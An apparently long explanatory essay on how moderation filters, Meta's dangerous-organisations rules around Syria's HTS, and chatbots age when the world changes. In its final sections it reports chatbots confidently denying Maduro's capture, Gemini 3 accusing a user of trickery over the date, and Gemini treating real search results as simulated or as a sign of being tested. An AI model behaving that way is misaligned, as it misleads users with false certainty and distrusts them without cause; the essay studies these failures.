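In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the data into five four-month blocks and trained a classifier on each. Testing on later blocks lowered the F1 score by up to 0.31, while testing on earlier ones made little or no difference. They suggest that this is because news stories build on older ones, so later comments still contain much of the earlier vocabulary.

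### Missed abuse or false alarms

A drop in F1 could mean that the older classifier rejected harmless comments about the pandemic, that it let new kinds of abuse through, or both. The monthly precision and recall figures that Justen and colleagues report do not show which, because they must be averages over abusive and acceptable comments. In March, the older classifier had a precision of 0.633, a recall of 0.603 and an F1 of 0.525, but the F1 for a single class always lies between its precision and recall.

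Such averages don't show whether a filter flags too much or too little. Suppose there are 100 abusive and 100 acceptable comments. One filter flags 90 of the abusive comments and 60 of the acceptable ones, while another flags 40 and 10. The first is far too strict and the second far too lenient, but averaged across the two classes, both have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.63.

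Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, report the two classes separately. They compared random and time-ordered splits on five datasets in four languages, keeping the share of abuse the same in training and test data, so a change in the base rate cannot explain the results. Their figures give both error rates:

| Dataset | Time span | Abuse missed, random → time-ordered | Harmless posts flagged, random → time-ordered |
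|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets (sexism, racism) | 33 months | 16% → 60% | 8% → 3% |
| English tweets (general abuse) | 10 days | 16% → 23% | 2% → 2% |
| Spanish tweets (hate speech) | 10 months | 45% → 58% | 10% → 3% |
| Italian tweets (hate speech) | 26 months | 50% → 69% | 5% → 5% |
| Chinese Weibo comments (sexism) | 8 years | 36% → 25% | 11% → 19% |

In four of the five datasets, the models trained on older posts missed more abuse, and in two of those they also raised fewer false alarms. The nurses in Michigan experienced the opposite. A filter that recognises abuse by vocabulary tends to classify unfamiliar insults as harmless.

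The Chinese model made the opposite kind of error. For example, one comment said that domestic violence can affect either sex and that mental and physical violence are equally harmful, and the model classified it as sexist. Jin and colleagues attribute such errors to words that often appear in abusive comments.

The largest increase in missed abuse, in the first English dataset, resulted from how the tweets were collected. They came from Twitter searches for several terms, including the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest, and most of the abusive tweets in the later part are about its contestants. The model had no information about contestants such as Kat and Andre, so it failed to flag tweets by viewers who wanted to slap Kat. New targets of abuse appear all the time, but they rarely account for most of the abuse.

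Because abuse is rare, even a filter whose main fault is missing it can produce mostly false alarms. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets sampled from one day in September 2022, and on average 0.7% were hateful. Among 10,000 such posts, a filter with the Italian model's later error rates would catch 22 of the 70 hateful ones and flag 536 harmless ones.

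### Words that gain or lose a hostile meaning

New names and topics account for much of the decline in these studies, but familiar words can also change meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a kind of ham that became a political insult in Britain. Justen and colleagues mention "sick" and "wicked", which can now be compliments.

When a word becomes an insult, its old meaning usually survives. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) searched for such words in newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024, and narrowed 21,263 candidates to 19. "Snowflake", "ratchet" and "karen" are typical examples of the pattern. A filter that assigns one weight to each word can't handle these, because any weight high enough to catch the insult also penalizes comments about the weather or tools.

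Language models can use the surrounding sentence, but Franzese and colleagues warn that these models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. When the researchers used a model to sort candidate words, they therefore showed it only each word's dictionary definition, not the word itself.

Slurs can become more acceptable in some uses and less acceptable in others at the same time. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) describes three slurs that members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use among themselves to express pride or friendship. The b-word, an insult to women, is now so ordinary that it appears in the names of restaurants and a lip balm. The n-word remains taboo for outsiders, though Black speakers have reclaimed it. The f-word, a slur against gay men, was common in mainstream entertainment in the early 2000s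 but became much less acceptable in the 2010s. A filter trained on the attitudes of 2003 might be too lenient with outsiders who use the f-word, while one trained on later attitudes might be too strict with gay men who use it about themselves.

There may be no single right answer for a filter to learn. Chance and colleagues asked members of each community to judge 100 posts per slur, and they often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random judgments, their agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word.

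### Twenty language models and a falling base rate

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested whether 20 language models, including GPT-4o and several small open models, could keep up with such changes. In the first experiment, the models labelled Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022 as hateful or not. Most models' F1 scores for hateful posts fell over the period, while their scores for other posts rose. GPT-4o did best overall, but its score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The score for mT0-large, an open model, fell from 0.50 to 0.38. The researchers argue that models rely too much on older associations between words and therefore miss newer ones.

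The published scores suggest a simpler explanation, which is that hateful posts became a smaller share of the test data. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, evidently because it called almost everything harmless. If a model always answers "harmless", its F1 for harmless posts is 2q ÷ (1 + q), where q is their share of the data. FLAN-T5-small's score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83, so the share of hateful posts must have fallen from about 50% to 29%. That drop alone lowers precision on hateful posts, and therefore F1.

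The base rate and the two F1 scores together determine each model's error rates. In both 2017 and 2022, mT0-large caught about 49% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 44% of the others, so its apparent decline between those years came entirely from a change in the base rate. GPT-4o caught between 81% and 88% of hateful posts each year and wrongly flagged between 31% and 37% of the rest, with no steady trend in either rate.

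The experiment is also a weak test of ageing because few of the posts were written after the models' *knowledge cutoffs*, the dates after which their training data contains little or nothing. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, after the last post in the test.

The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences, in which the second sentence replaced an ordinary expression in the first with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". The correct label was the same for both, but six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4%, and Perspective API, a widely used abuse filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, in 2.9%. Some answers might have changed with any synonym, so these rates are an upper limit on the effect of novelty. Several models never changed their answer because they gave every sentence the same label.

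Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings in these experiments with their rankings on four standard hate speech benchmarks. They found little relation and concluded that high benchmark scores don't guarantee good performance as language changes. That is plausible, but with only 20 models, the margins of error are wide and include zero for all eight correlations.

### Why sentiment ages less

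Abuse filters seem to age faster than some other text classifiers. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested ten language models on several tasks after training them on tweets, with and without examples from the test period. Leaving out those examples lowered accuracy in detecting hate speech by 4.5 points on average. It lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points in identifying a tweet's topic and not at all in telling positive tweets from negative ones, although the test tweets for this last task were at least a year newer than the training data.

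The proposed explanation is that hate speech often concerns particular people and events, while a reader can usually recognise sentiment from the rest of the sentence. "I think I'm in love" is as positive now as it was in 2014. Performance also declined consistently on two other tasks that involve recognising names.

The decline in hate speech detection was consistent across models, but all ten were tested on the same tweets, which dated from 4 to 14 March 2015 and came from the English dataset with the cooking contest. The errors that recent examples most reliably corrected were again about Kat and Andre. The training sets also contained different shares of hate speech. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados made the shares equal, the average benefit of recent examples fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and for two models it disappeared. The comparison is good evidence that filters age when the targets of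 abuse change, but it can't show how fast hate speech detection ages in general.

### Training on newer text

The easiest repair would be to train a language model on recent unlabelled posts. Röttger (2023), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, set out to test this on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Only 1,941 posts a month had labels, and about 8.6% of those were hateful. This left fewer than 170 hateful posts a month for both training and testing, too few for stable results.

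Röttger therefore switched to a related task with plenty of data, predicting which of five political forums on Reddit a comment came from, using comments from a 36-month period. Before training the language model BERT on labelled comments, he trained it on a million unlabelled news comments, either from the test month or from all months. Using news comments from the test month made the model slightly better at predicting missing words but no better at identifying the forum. With 20,000 labelled comments from the test month, the average F1 was 46.1 out of 100 after training on that month's news comments and 46.0 after training on news comments from all months.

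The model had learned names such as Kavanaugh from recent news about the judge, whose nomination to the US Supreme Court dominated the autumn of 2018. But people on all five forums were discussing him, so his name didn't help the model tell the forums apart. Röttger expects recent text to help more when a new word appears mostly in hateful posts, such as the slurs against East Asians that spread during the pandemic.

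Training on labelled examples from the same month as the test comments raised F1 by 5.1% compared with training on the same number of examples from all 36 months. A deployed filter can't have this advantage, because it judges comments before moderators have labelled that month's examples. When the model was tested on the month immediately after its training data, the gain was 1.1%. That is still encouraging, because the comparison model had trained on comments from the whole period, including later months.

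The other studies also suggest that recent labels help more than recent text. Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested ten models on hate speech. The models' general training had included text from March 2015, but all ten still did worse without labelled examples from that month. Florio and colleagues (2020), cited by Jin and colleagues, found that newer labelled tweets greatly improved Italian hate speech models, but a larger number of old ones did not.

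Jin and colleagues tried two other repairs on the English tweets about sexism and racism. A model already trained on 11 hate speech datasets lost 12.9 points of F1 in the time-ordered test, while an ordinary model lost 16.9. Deleting words tied to particular topics, mostly names and hashtags from the cooking show, reduced the loss to 9.9 points. But the score on later tweets rose by only 0.3 points, so the gap narrowed mainly because the model did worse in the random test.

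Moderators produce new training labels when they review comments, so a filter that reduces their workload also leaves fewer new labels. When the *New York Times* introduced Perspective in 2017, the software reportedly approved about 20% of comments without human review. If an outdated filter mainly misses new kinds of abuse, many of its errors will be among the comments that no moderator reads. A newspaper could find some of these errors by having moderators review a random sample of automatically approved comments.

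### Policies written in plain language

Many websites will soon have to replace their filter anyway. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another service. Many alternatives are language models that receive the moderation policy as written instructions. If a word's meaning changes, a website can in principle edit the instructions instead of collecting new examples.

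*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this idea on the 300 posts containing reclaimed or hostile slurs. It compared the judgments of four moderation systems and four general language models with the majority judgment of community members. Agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile one as harmful, but it was designed to screen requests to chatbots rather than social media posts.

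Adding definitions of reclaimed and hostile use to the instructions raised the F1 scores of four systems, including GPT-4o, but lowered those of two others. Adding a sentence that said reclaimed slurs are allowed raised the score of Google's ShieldGemma from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for hostile ones, so some of the gain came from greater leniency towards both. WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 could not be corrected this way, because their policies are not part of the instructions a website can change.

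Stale priors probably don't explain all of these failures. People were already reclaiming slurs when developers trained these systems, so some of the models may have been wrong from the start. The low agreement among community members also limits how well any system could score. Chance and Chang's audit, published in November 2026, covers older systems such as GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, so it doesn't show whether moderation models released in 2026 handle reclaimed slurs better.

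## Meta's terrorism rules and the change of power in Syria

A moderation policy can become outdated when the people it covers change, even if the words used about them stay the same. In December 2024, an armed group that Meta listed as terrorist overthrew the government of Syria, and its leader soon became president. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had been removing posts that repeated the group's statements. Over the next few months, Meta loosened its written rules in stages, but it has not said publicly whether it also adjusted the software that enforces them.

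### What the list forbids

Meta keeps a list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, such as terrorists, drug cartels and hate groups. Those on the list may not have accounts, and Meta limits what other users can post about them. Meta's public policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, divides the list into two tiers. Tier 1 has the stricter rules and covers those who do serious harm, for instance by organising violence against civilians. It includes groups that the US government lists as Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs) or Specially Designated Global Terrorists (SDGTs). Tier 2 includes armed groups that fight soldiers without deliberately targeting civilians.

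Users may not celebrate a Tier 1 group's violence, claim to belong to the group or support it. Support includes sending money and passing on the group's official statements. A user who quotes a listed leader therefore needs to add a caption that condemns the group, discusses it neutrally or reports news about it. If the user's intention is unclear, Meta removes the post.

This default is a written threat prior. Under it, a missing caption counts as a sign of danger, either because Meta expects most such posts to be propaganda or because it considers it worse to miss propaganda than to lose news. Either judgment could be reasonable in an ordinary month but wrong during a war.

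Users can't look up who is on the list. Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated in October 2026, explains that publishing the details would create security and legal risks and help dangerous groups get around the rules. The Intercept published a leaked copy of the list in 2021. The Intercept (2023) reported that the list had thousands of entries and that Meta had admitted internally to removing more speech than it intended.

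Meta can remove a group from its list if the group's behaviour changes. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* set out the current test in January 2024. The group must not be on the FTO or SDGT list, or on the US list of drug kingpins. It must no longer be involved in violence or hate, and must not be a symbol of either or serve as a means of inciting more.

### Three removed posts

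Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) grew out of al-Nusra Front, once al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria. In late 2024 it was on the UN Security Council's sanctions list and both US terrorism lists. On 27 November it began an offensive against the government of Bashar al-Assad, advancing south from its stronghold in Idlib.

The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) concerns two posts that Meta removed during the offensive. The Board is an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but can reject its recommendations.

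On 28 November, a Facebook user who later described themselves as a journalist posted a video in which an HTS commander urged his fighters to attack their enemies and "suffocate them", and told Assad's soldiers that they could only die, flee or defect. Another user reported the video almost immediately, and Meta removed it within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views.

On 7 December, the administrator of a public page posted a photograph of the HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with part of a speech he had given that day. In it, al-Sharaa praised his fighters for freeing prisoners and told them to "not waste a single bullet except in the chests of your enemy". Meta's systems detected the post automatically and removed it within minutes. HTS entered Damascus the next day, and Assad's government fell.

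Meta gave both users a severe strike, stopped them from broadcasting live and reduced the reach of their pages. Both appealed to the company without success, then appealed to the Board.

The Oversight Board's *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* describes another removal that December. In a Facebook discussion about Assad's flight to Moscow, one user referred to HTS as "Islamists from Al-Qaeda". Another replied that HTS was one of the groups that had driven Assad away, and linked to its Wikipedia article. Meta removed the reply. When the Board asked about the removal, Meta agreed that the user had expressed no positive judgment of HTS and restored the comment.

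That removal would have been wrong even if HTS had been as dangerous as before, because the policy already allowed neutral discussion. It is evidence of poor enforcement and doesn't show that anything had gone out of date. The Board's decision does not establish whether software or a human reviewer made the mistake.

Every member of the Board agreed that the two posts of speeches broke the rule as written, because the users had passed on HTS's statements without showing why they were sharing them. The system that detected al-Sharaa's photograph also found what Meta wanted it to find, so if anything was out of date, it was the rule.

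### Exceptions for a president

In early December 2024, Meta applied its emergency procedure, the Crisis Policy Protocol, to Syria. Under the protocol, it removed calls for civilians to take up arms and posts that exposed people as associates of the Assad regime. But it kept its ban on sharing HTS's statements.

Al-Sharaa became interim president in early 2025. On 25 February, eleven weeks after the fall of Damascus, Meta issued confidential guidance that allowed users to share his official communications, such as speeches, interviews and press releases. The permission was temporary and covered only what he said as president. Meta continued to remove posts that glorified or supported HTS. It told the Board that the guidance would not have permitted the 7 December post, because al-Sharaa was still a rebel commander when he gave that speech.

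On 20 May, Meta widened the guidance to let users mention al-Sharaa in general, even favourably. His organisation, HTS, remained on the list, and Meta had no similar guidance for anyone else in the transitional government, although many former HTS members held senior posts.

The public first learned of the February guidance on 13 May, when the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2025) announced the case. By then, Syrians had been allowed to share their president's statements for eleven weeks without knowing it. The Board objected that people can't follow a rule they don't know about. Secrecy also makes an exception less useful, because a user who received a strike in December has little reason to post similar content in March.

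SMEX, a digital rights organisation for West Asia and North Africa, told the Board that nobody outside Meta could tell whether al-Sharaa was still on the list. It asked Meta to announce publicly when it delists someone.

### The dispute within the Oversight Board

On 2 October 2025, the Board ordered Meta to restore both speeches. All its members accepted that the posts also broke a separate rule against threats of violence, but they disagreed about whether Meta should have allowed the posts anyway because of their news value.

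The majority argued that civilians needed the information. Assad's government controlled the traditional media and arrested people who posted opposition news, so many Syrians relied on social media to learn how close the fighting was. The commander's video announced a new phase of the war, and al-Sharaa's speech indicated that his forces were heading for Damascus. The majority thought such statements could help people decide how to stay safe.

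It also thought that removing the posts had prevented little or no violence. The speeches were addressed to HTS fighters, and bystanders who shared them on Facebook did not make those fighters more likely to attack. SMEX mentions that the rebels made announcements through their own channels, which supports this point.

The minority saw two orders to kill from influential leaders whose followers were likely to obey. HTS had recently taken part in serious violations of international law. In the minority's view, the posts told civilians almost nothing that would help them stay safe, and Syrians could find other, more objective updates on social media. If Meta let third parties repost such orders without comment, a banned group could in practice keep a presence on Facebook.

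The two sides also disagreed about precedent. In earlier cases from Sudan and Ethiopia's Tigray region, the Board had supported removing posts that contained threats by armed forces. The minority considered the Syrian posts much the same. The majority replied that the Tigray post came from a warring party's own account, and that the Sudanese video exposed a prisoner and had a caption that seemed to endorse the threat.

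The majority has the better argument on the risk of violence, because a Facebook copy of a speech seems unlikely to have changed what HTS fighters did. Its case for the posts' usefulness is weaker, because the Board had no data on what else Syrians could read that week and so could not show how much they lost when these posts disappeared.

SMEX went further than the majority and argued that the posts broke neither rule. Meta permits some threats against violent actors, and SMEX thought that Assad's army should count as one. Meta's rules allowed calls for violence against listed groups but not against regular armies, so Assad's supporters could threaten HTS on Facebook but HTS's supporters could not threaten Assad's soldiers. According to the Board, Assad's forces and their allies were responsible for the vast majority of the hundreds of thousands of deaths since 2011. This imbalance was as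 serious in 2015 as in 2024, so it was a flaw in the rule from the start rather than an outdated prior.

### A dangerous group and a weak sign

The minority's position implies that Meta's prior was still right in December 2024. The majority did not really claim otherwise, since it never argued that HTS had become harmless and based its decision only on what Meta could have known at the time, before anyone knew who would win.

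The majority did dispute what a missing caption means. It pointed out that people write less in a crisis, and that under a repressive government they may have good reasons not to explain themselves. Their readers may still understand why they shared something, even if an outsider can't.

A sign can become less reliable in this way even as the danger grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 people a day quote HTS without a caption in an ordinary month, and 30 of them are spreading propaganda. During the offensive, 5,000 people a day do so, including 300 propagandists. Propaganda has increased tenfold, but its share of these posts has fallen from 60% to 6%. A company might still remove them all if it believed that propaganda could get people killed, but it would be removing far more news than before.

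Nobody knows how the harm this rule prevents compares with the information lost. To find out, the Board recommended a study of posts removed under the rule in several conflicts, for example over six months. Meta said in its December 2025 response, *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict*, that it was consulting experts but did not expect to carry out formal research. It described the recommendation as partly implemented and promised no further updates.

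### When a terrorist listing is out of date

Governments and the United Nations revised their own listings one at a time, over more than a year. The Syrian Network for Human Rights' *Delisting Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and al-Nusra from UN Sanctions* (2026) traces most of the sequence:

| Date | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | United States | Removed HTS from the FTO list |
| October 2025 | United Kingdom | Removed HTS from its list of banned terrorist organisations |
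| November 2025 | UN Security Council | Lifted sanctions on al-Sharaa personally |
| December 2025 | Canada | Removed HTS from its terrorist list |
| February 2026 | UN Security Council | Removed al-Nusra Front, including HTS, from its sanctions list |
| August 2026 | United States | Removed HTS from the SDGT list |

When the Oversight Board ruled in October 2025, Meta was still evaluating whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) qualified for removal from its own list. HTS did not qualify under the published test, which rules out delisting a group that the US designates as either a Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) or a Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT). The US decision in July had ended only the FTO designation. A State Department spokesperson told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that HTS was still listed as an alias of al-Nusra Front, which remained an SDGT.

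The US Treasury, in turn, could not take HTS off the SDGT list until the UN Security Council had acted, according to the Washington Institute's *Delisting Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*. Arab News' *In major policy shift on Syria, UN Security Council lifts sanctions* (2026) reports that the Council's committee removed HTS from its sanctions list on 27 February 2026. The US removed it from the SDGT list on 24 August.

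By then the American designation had little practical effect. Al-Monitor's *US lifts Syria's terror designation after 47 years* (2026) explains that waivers and licences issued the previous summer already permitted dealings with the Syrian government. But Meta's test depends on whether a group is on the list, regardless of waivers, so for about a year the designation could still keep HTS on Meta's list. Designation did not prevent narrower exceptions, since al-Sharaa was himself an SDGT when Meta issued the February guidance.

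A government may also delist a group for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is. The US Treasury Secretary presented the August decisions as a way to encourage investment in Syria. The Washington Institute suggested that delisting HTS could show other jihadists a political route to legitimacy. These may be good reasons for a foreign policy, but a social network can't judge from them whether posts quoting HTS are likely to lead to violence.

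The evidence on HTS itself is mixed. The Washington Institute describes eight years of change in which the group renounced the global jihadist movement and the organisations to which it had once sworn allegiance. But a 2024 UN report found that its members had tortured people and killed civilians without trial. In Just Security, a former head of the State Department's designations office warned that removing the FTO designation carried risks, given al-Sharaa's past links to ISIS and al-Qaeda. SMEX, which opposed removing the speeches, cites Amnesty International's finding that groups affiliated with the new government targeted Alawite civilians in March 2025.

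People who give most weight to the group's break with al-Qaeda could say the listing was outdated years before the offensive, while those who give more weight to the killings in March 2025 could defend it long after al-Sharaa took office. The group's dissolution makes it harder to judge whether the listing is outdated. Al-Sharaa ordered HTS to disband, and an organisation that no longer exists can hardly be involved in violence, but its former members now hold power. Meta's test doesn't specify whether their conduct still counts as the group's.

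Since August 2026, the SDGT listing has no longer kept Meta from removing HTS from its own list. Meta restated the three conditions in October 2026, but it does not appear to have announced a decision about HTS. Because Meta's list is secret, users can't tell whether the group is still on it.

### Whether the detectors changed

Meta's list and guidance are documents that people can edit, but its detectors are separate. The company says it uses AI to find prohibited video, images, audio and text, as well as logos and depictions of violence. It also offers other platforms a free tool that finds copies of images and videos already identified as terrorist content. Neither Meta nor the Board has said which method detected al-Sharaa's photograph.

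The Board's ruling describes the guidance of February and May 2025 in some detail, including an instruction to reviewers to remove presidential statements that break other rules. However, the ruling, Meta's December 2025 response and the company's October 2026 account of its methods do not mention any change to the detectors. It is therefore unknown whether Meta retrained them, added an exception, sent more of their detections to human reviewers or left them unchanged.

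The work required would depend on how the system detects violations. Engineers can delete an image from a system that looks for copies of known images, or edit the list in one that searches for names. But a model trained on past removals may have learned to associate al-Sharaa's face or phrases with a violation, and engineers would probably have to retrain it.

The February exception would also have been difficult to automate. Meta allowed a photograph of al-Sharaa with a quotation if he had spoken as president but not if he had spoken as a rebel commander, so a detector would have needed the date of the quotation. The May guidance simplified his case by allowing favourable mentions too. However, Meta still forbade praise for HTS, and many older pictures and speeches are about both him and the group.

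Human reviewers could correct a detector's mistakes if they checked each post before removal, but the post of 7 December disappeared within minutes of going up, so they may not have checked it. Getting an exception took much longer. Only Meta's content policy team can grant an allowance for newsworthy posts, and it granted just 32 in the year to June 2024 and none in the months before Assad fell. The two speeches had been offline for about ten months when the Board ordered their return.

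The Oversight Board had already treated guidance and automation as separate problems in 2021, when it ruled on an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. According to Reuters' *Facebook 'lost' important rule on dangerous individuals for three years* (2021), the company had misplaced its guidance on an exemption relevant to such posts. The Board told Facebook to restore the guidance, train its moderators and evaluate its automated moderation. In the Syrian case, the Board made three recommendations but did not ask for a check of the detectors.

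The Oversight Board recommended that Meta create a way to suspend, during a conflict, its ban on sharing listed groups' statements, or at least the penalties for doing so. This would give Meta something like the Michigan hospital committee's power to pause sepsis alerts. In December 2025, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible. The company also promised to act on identical posts shared in the same context, where technically possible. That could restore copies of the two speeches, but not other statements by HTS.

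Outsiders have no error rates by which to judge this enforcement. When the Oversight Board asked Meta how it measures the accuracy of automated enforcement under this policy, Meta said it audits its decisions but did not describe its methods. It planned to share an overview of accuracy data with the Board in confidence. In an earlier opinion on "shaheed", an Arabic word with several meanings that is often translated as "martyr", the Board quoted Meta's admission that it "may be over-enforcing on significant amounts of speech", particularly among Arabic speakers.

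Meta could test whether its detectors kept up with its guidance by running them on a fixed set of posts that the 2025 guidance allows, like the test set described earlier for fraud models. If the detectors flagged the same posts before and after each change in the guidance, Meta had changed only the written rule.

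## Chatbots that took real events and dates for false

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, a search service that advertises accurate answers in real time. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces two of the replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and social media misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the question's premise.

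Claude first said it had no record of the event, then searched the web and corrected itself. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Google's chatbot also got the news right.

### When a missing record stops being evidence

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its training data contained nothing about the raid. If a president had been captured before the cutoff, thousands of news articles would have covered it, so the lack of any record would be a good reason to doubt the claim.

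Suppose, using invented figures, that 99% of real events this dramatic leave a record in the training data, and 5% of made-up ones leave something similar, such as a popular rumour. A missing record is then 95 times as common for made-up events as for real ones. If half the events users ask about are real, an event with no record has a 99% chance of being made up. For events dated after the training cutoff, a missing record is equally common for both kinds, so the chance stays at 50%.

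A model that keeps treating the missing record as proof has a stale prior, like the fraud model that kept relying on delivery addresses. ChatGPT's confident denial fits this explanation, although nobody outside OpenAI can check the cause.

U.S. forces did capture Nicolás Maduro, but plenty of fake images of the event circulated that morning, so a model that had learned to associate dramatic news with fakes would have had some reason for suspicion. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) exposed some of these images, and PolitiFact found an X user who said he had used AI to create one of soldiers escorting Maduro.

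The same mistake appeared in articles about Wired's test. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* describes the capture as a fabricated scenario that Wired used to test the chatbots. *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) calls it a "fictional event" with invented social media posts. It is unclear whether language models wrote these articles, but future models may train on them.

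### The knowledge cutoff and the decision to search

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). They asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the real problem was that the system is inconsistent about when it searches.

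Searching takes time and costs money, so chatbot companies use automated routing to decide which questions need it. They don't disclose how this works. The Tow Center suggests that a system may wrongly treat its training data as sufficient. That error would be hard for a model to correct, because without any sign that something has changed in Venezuela, it has no obvious reason to check.

Perplexity's explanation involves a threat prior more directly. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the flag led the system to use less computing power on its answer, so the answer may have relied on old information. If so, the system put less effort into checking a true claim because the claim looked suspicious.

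The Tow Center is right that a cutoff alone can't explain why the same chatbot gave different answers two days apart. But its evidence is one repeated question, and by 5 January a search could find far more news. The cutoff still explains why ChatGPT had no information about the event when it didn't search. Neither explanation shows why it was so certain, since it could have said that its information ended in 2024.

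Chatbots can reject a real event even after finding reports of it. Republic World (2026) asked several chatbots whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture, but presented them as speculative and wrongly rejected the premise.

The Tow Center objects to making users responsible for anticipating such errors. It argues that if a company advertises live search, a chatbot's failure to search when asked a simple question about current events is a product defect. It also warns that confident denials may persuade people who have read accurate news that someone has deceived them.

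### Models that dispute the date

A model can also reject the current date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Google's Gemini 3 one day before its release on 18 November 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts that the model rejected his statement that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When Karpathy offered evidence, the model accused him of trickery. It accepted the date only after it could search the web.

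A chatbot that can't check the date should guess one well after its training data ends, because developers need months to finish and release a model, and people then use it for months or years. Gemini 3, for example, was released to the public on 18 November 2025, so any guess before that date was wrong for every public user.

An earlier version, Gemini 2.5, had made a similar error while helping someone with a computer script. The user's April 2025 post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, quotes reasoning in which the model described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and blamed the computer's clock. When the user questioned this, Gemini apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

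Search did not fully solve the problem for Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026, its written reasoning still sometimes described accurate search results as simulated. In one case, it treated the current date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway, but only after extra reasoning about a world it treated as hypothetical.

In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that Gemini offered to add references about a war to a website. None of the links worked, and the model explained that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user current, high-quality links. The user suspected that the two had been trained differently, but the app may simply have searched the web.

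### What a date in the prompt changes

The simplest remedy is to state today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this works, using two measures of the year a model treats as current.

The first method was to ask the model for the year, and the second relied on grammar. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was", and given "In 2040 there", it should continue with "will". The researchers tried every year from 1950 to 2050 and compared the probability of past forms with that of present and future forms. The first year in which present and future forms were more likely counts as the model's current year under this test.

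In 13 models that had only learned to predict text, this grammatical year differed from the end of the training data by an average of ten months. It fell before the final year of the data in eight models, matched it in four and came after it in one. The answer to a direct question formed later, when developers trained the model to follow instructions. Before this training, one small model, OLMo2-1B, gave widely different years depending on how the question was worded, but afterwards it consistently answered 2023.

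The researchers then wrote different years into the system prompt, from 1900 to 2250. After they had trained OLMo2-1B on examples with the year in the prompt, it stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases. Its grammatical year matched in only 1.7%. Larger models also differed between the two tests:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Grammatical year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
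| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma3-27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53% |

These low figures probably understate how well putting a date in the prompt works in practice. Most of the years tested were decades or centuries away, but a deployed model usually needs to move forward only a year or two. OLMo2-1B's grammatical year did shift between 2019 and 2030, and it reached 2029 when the prompt gave that year.

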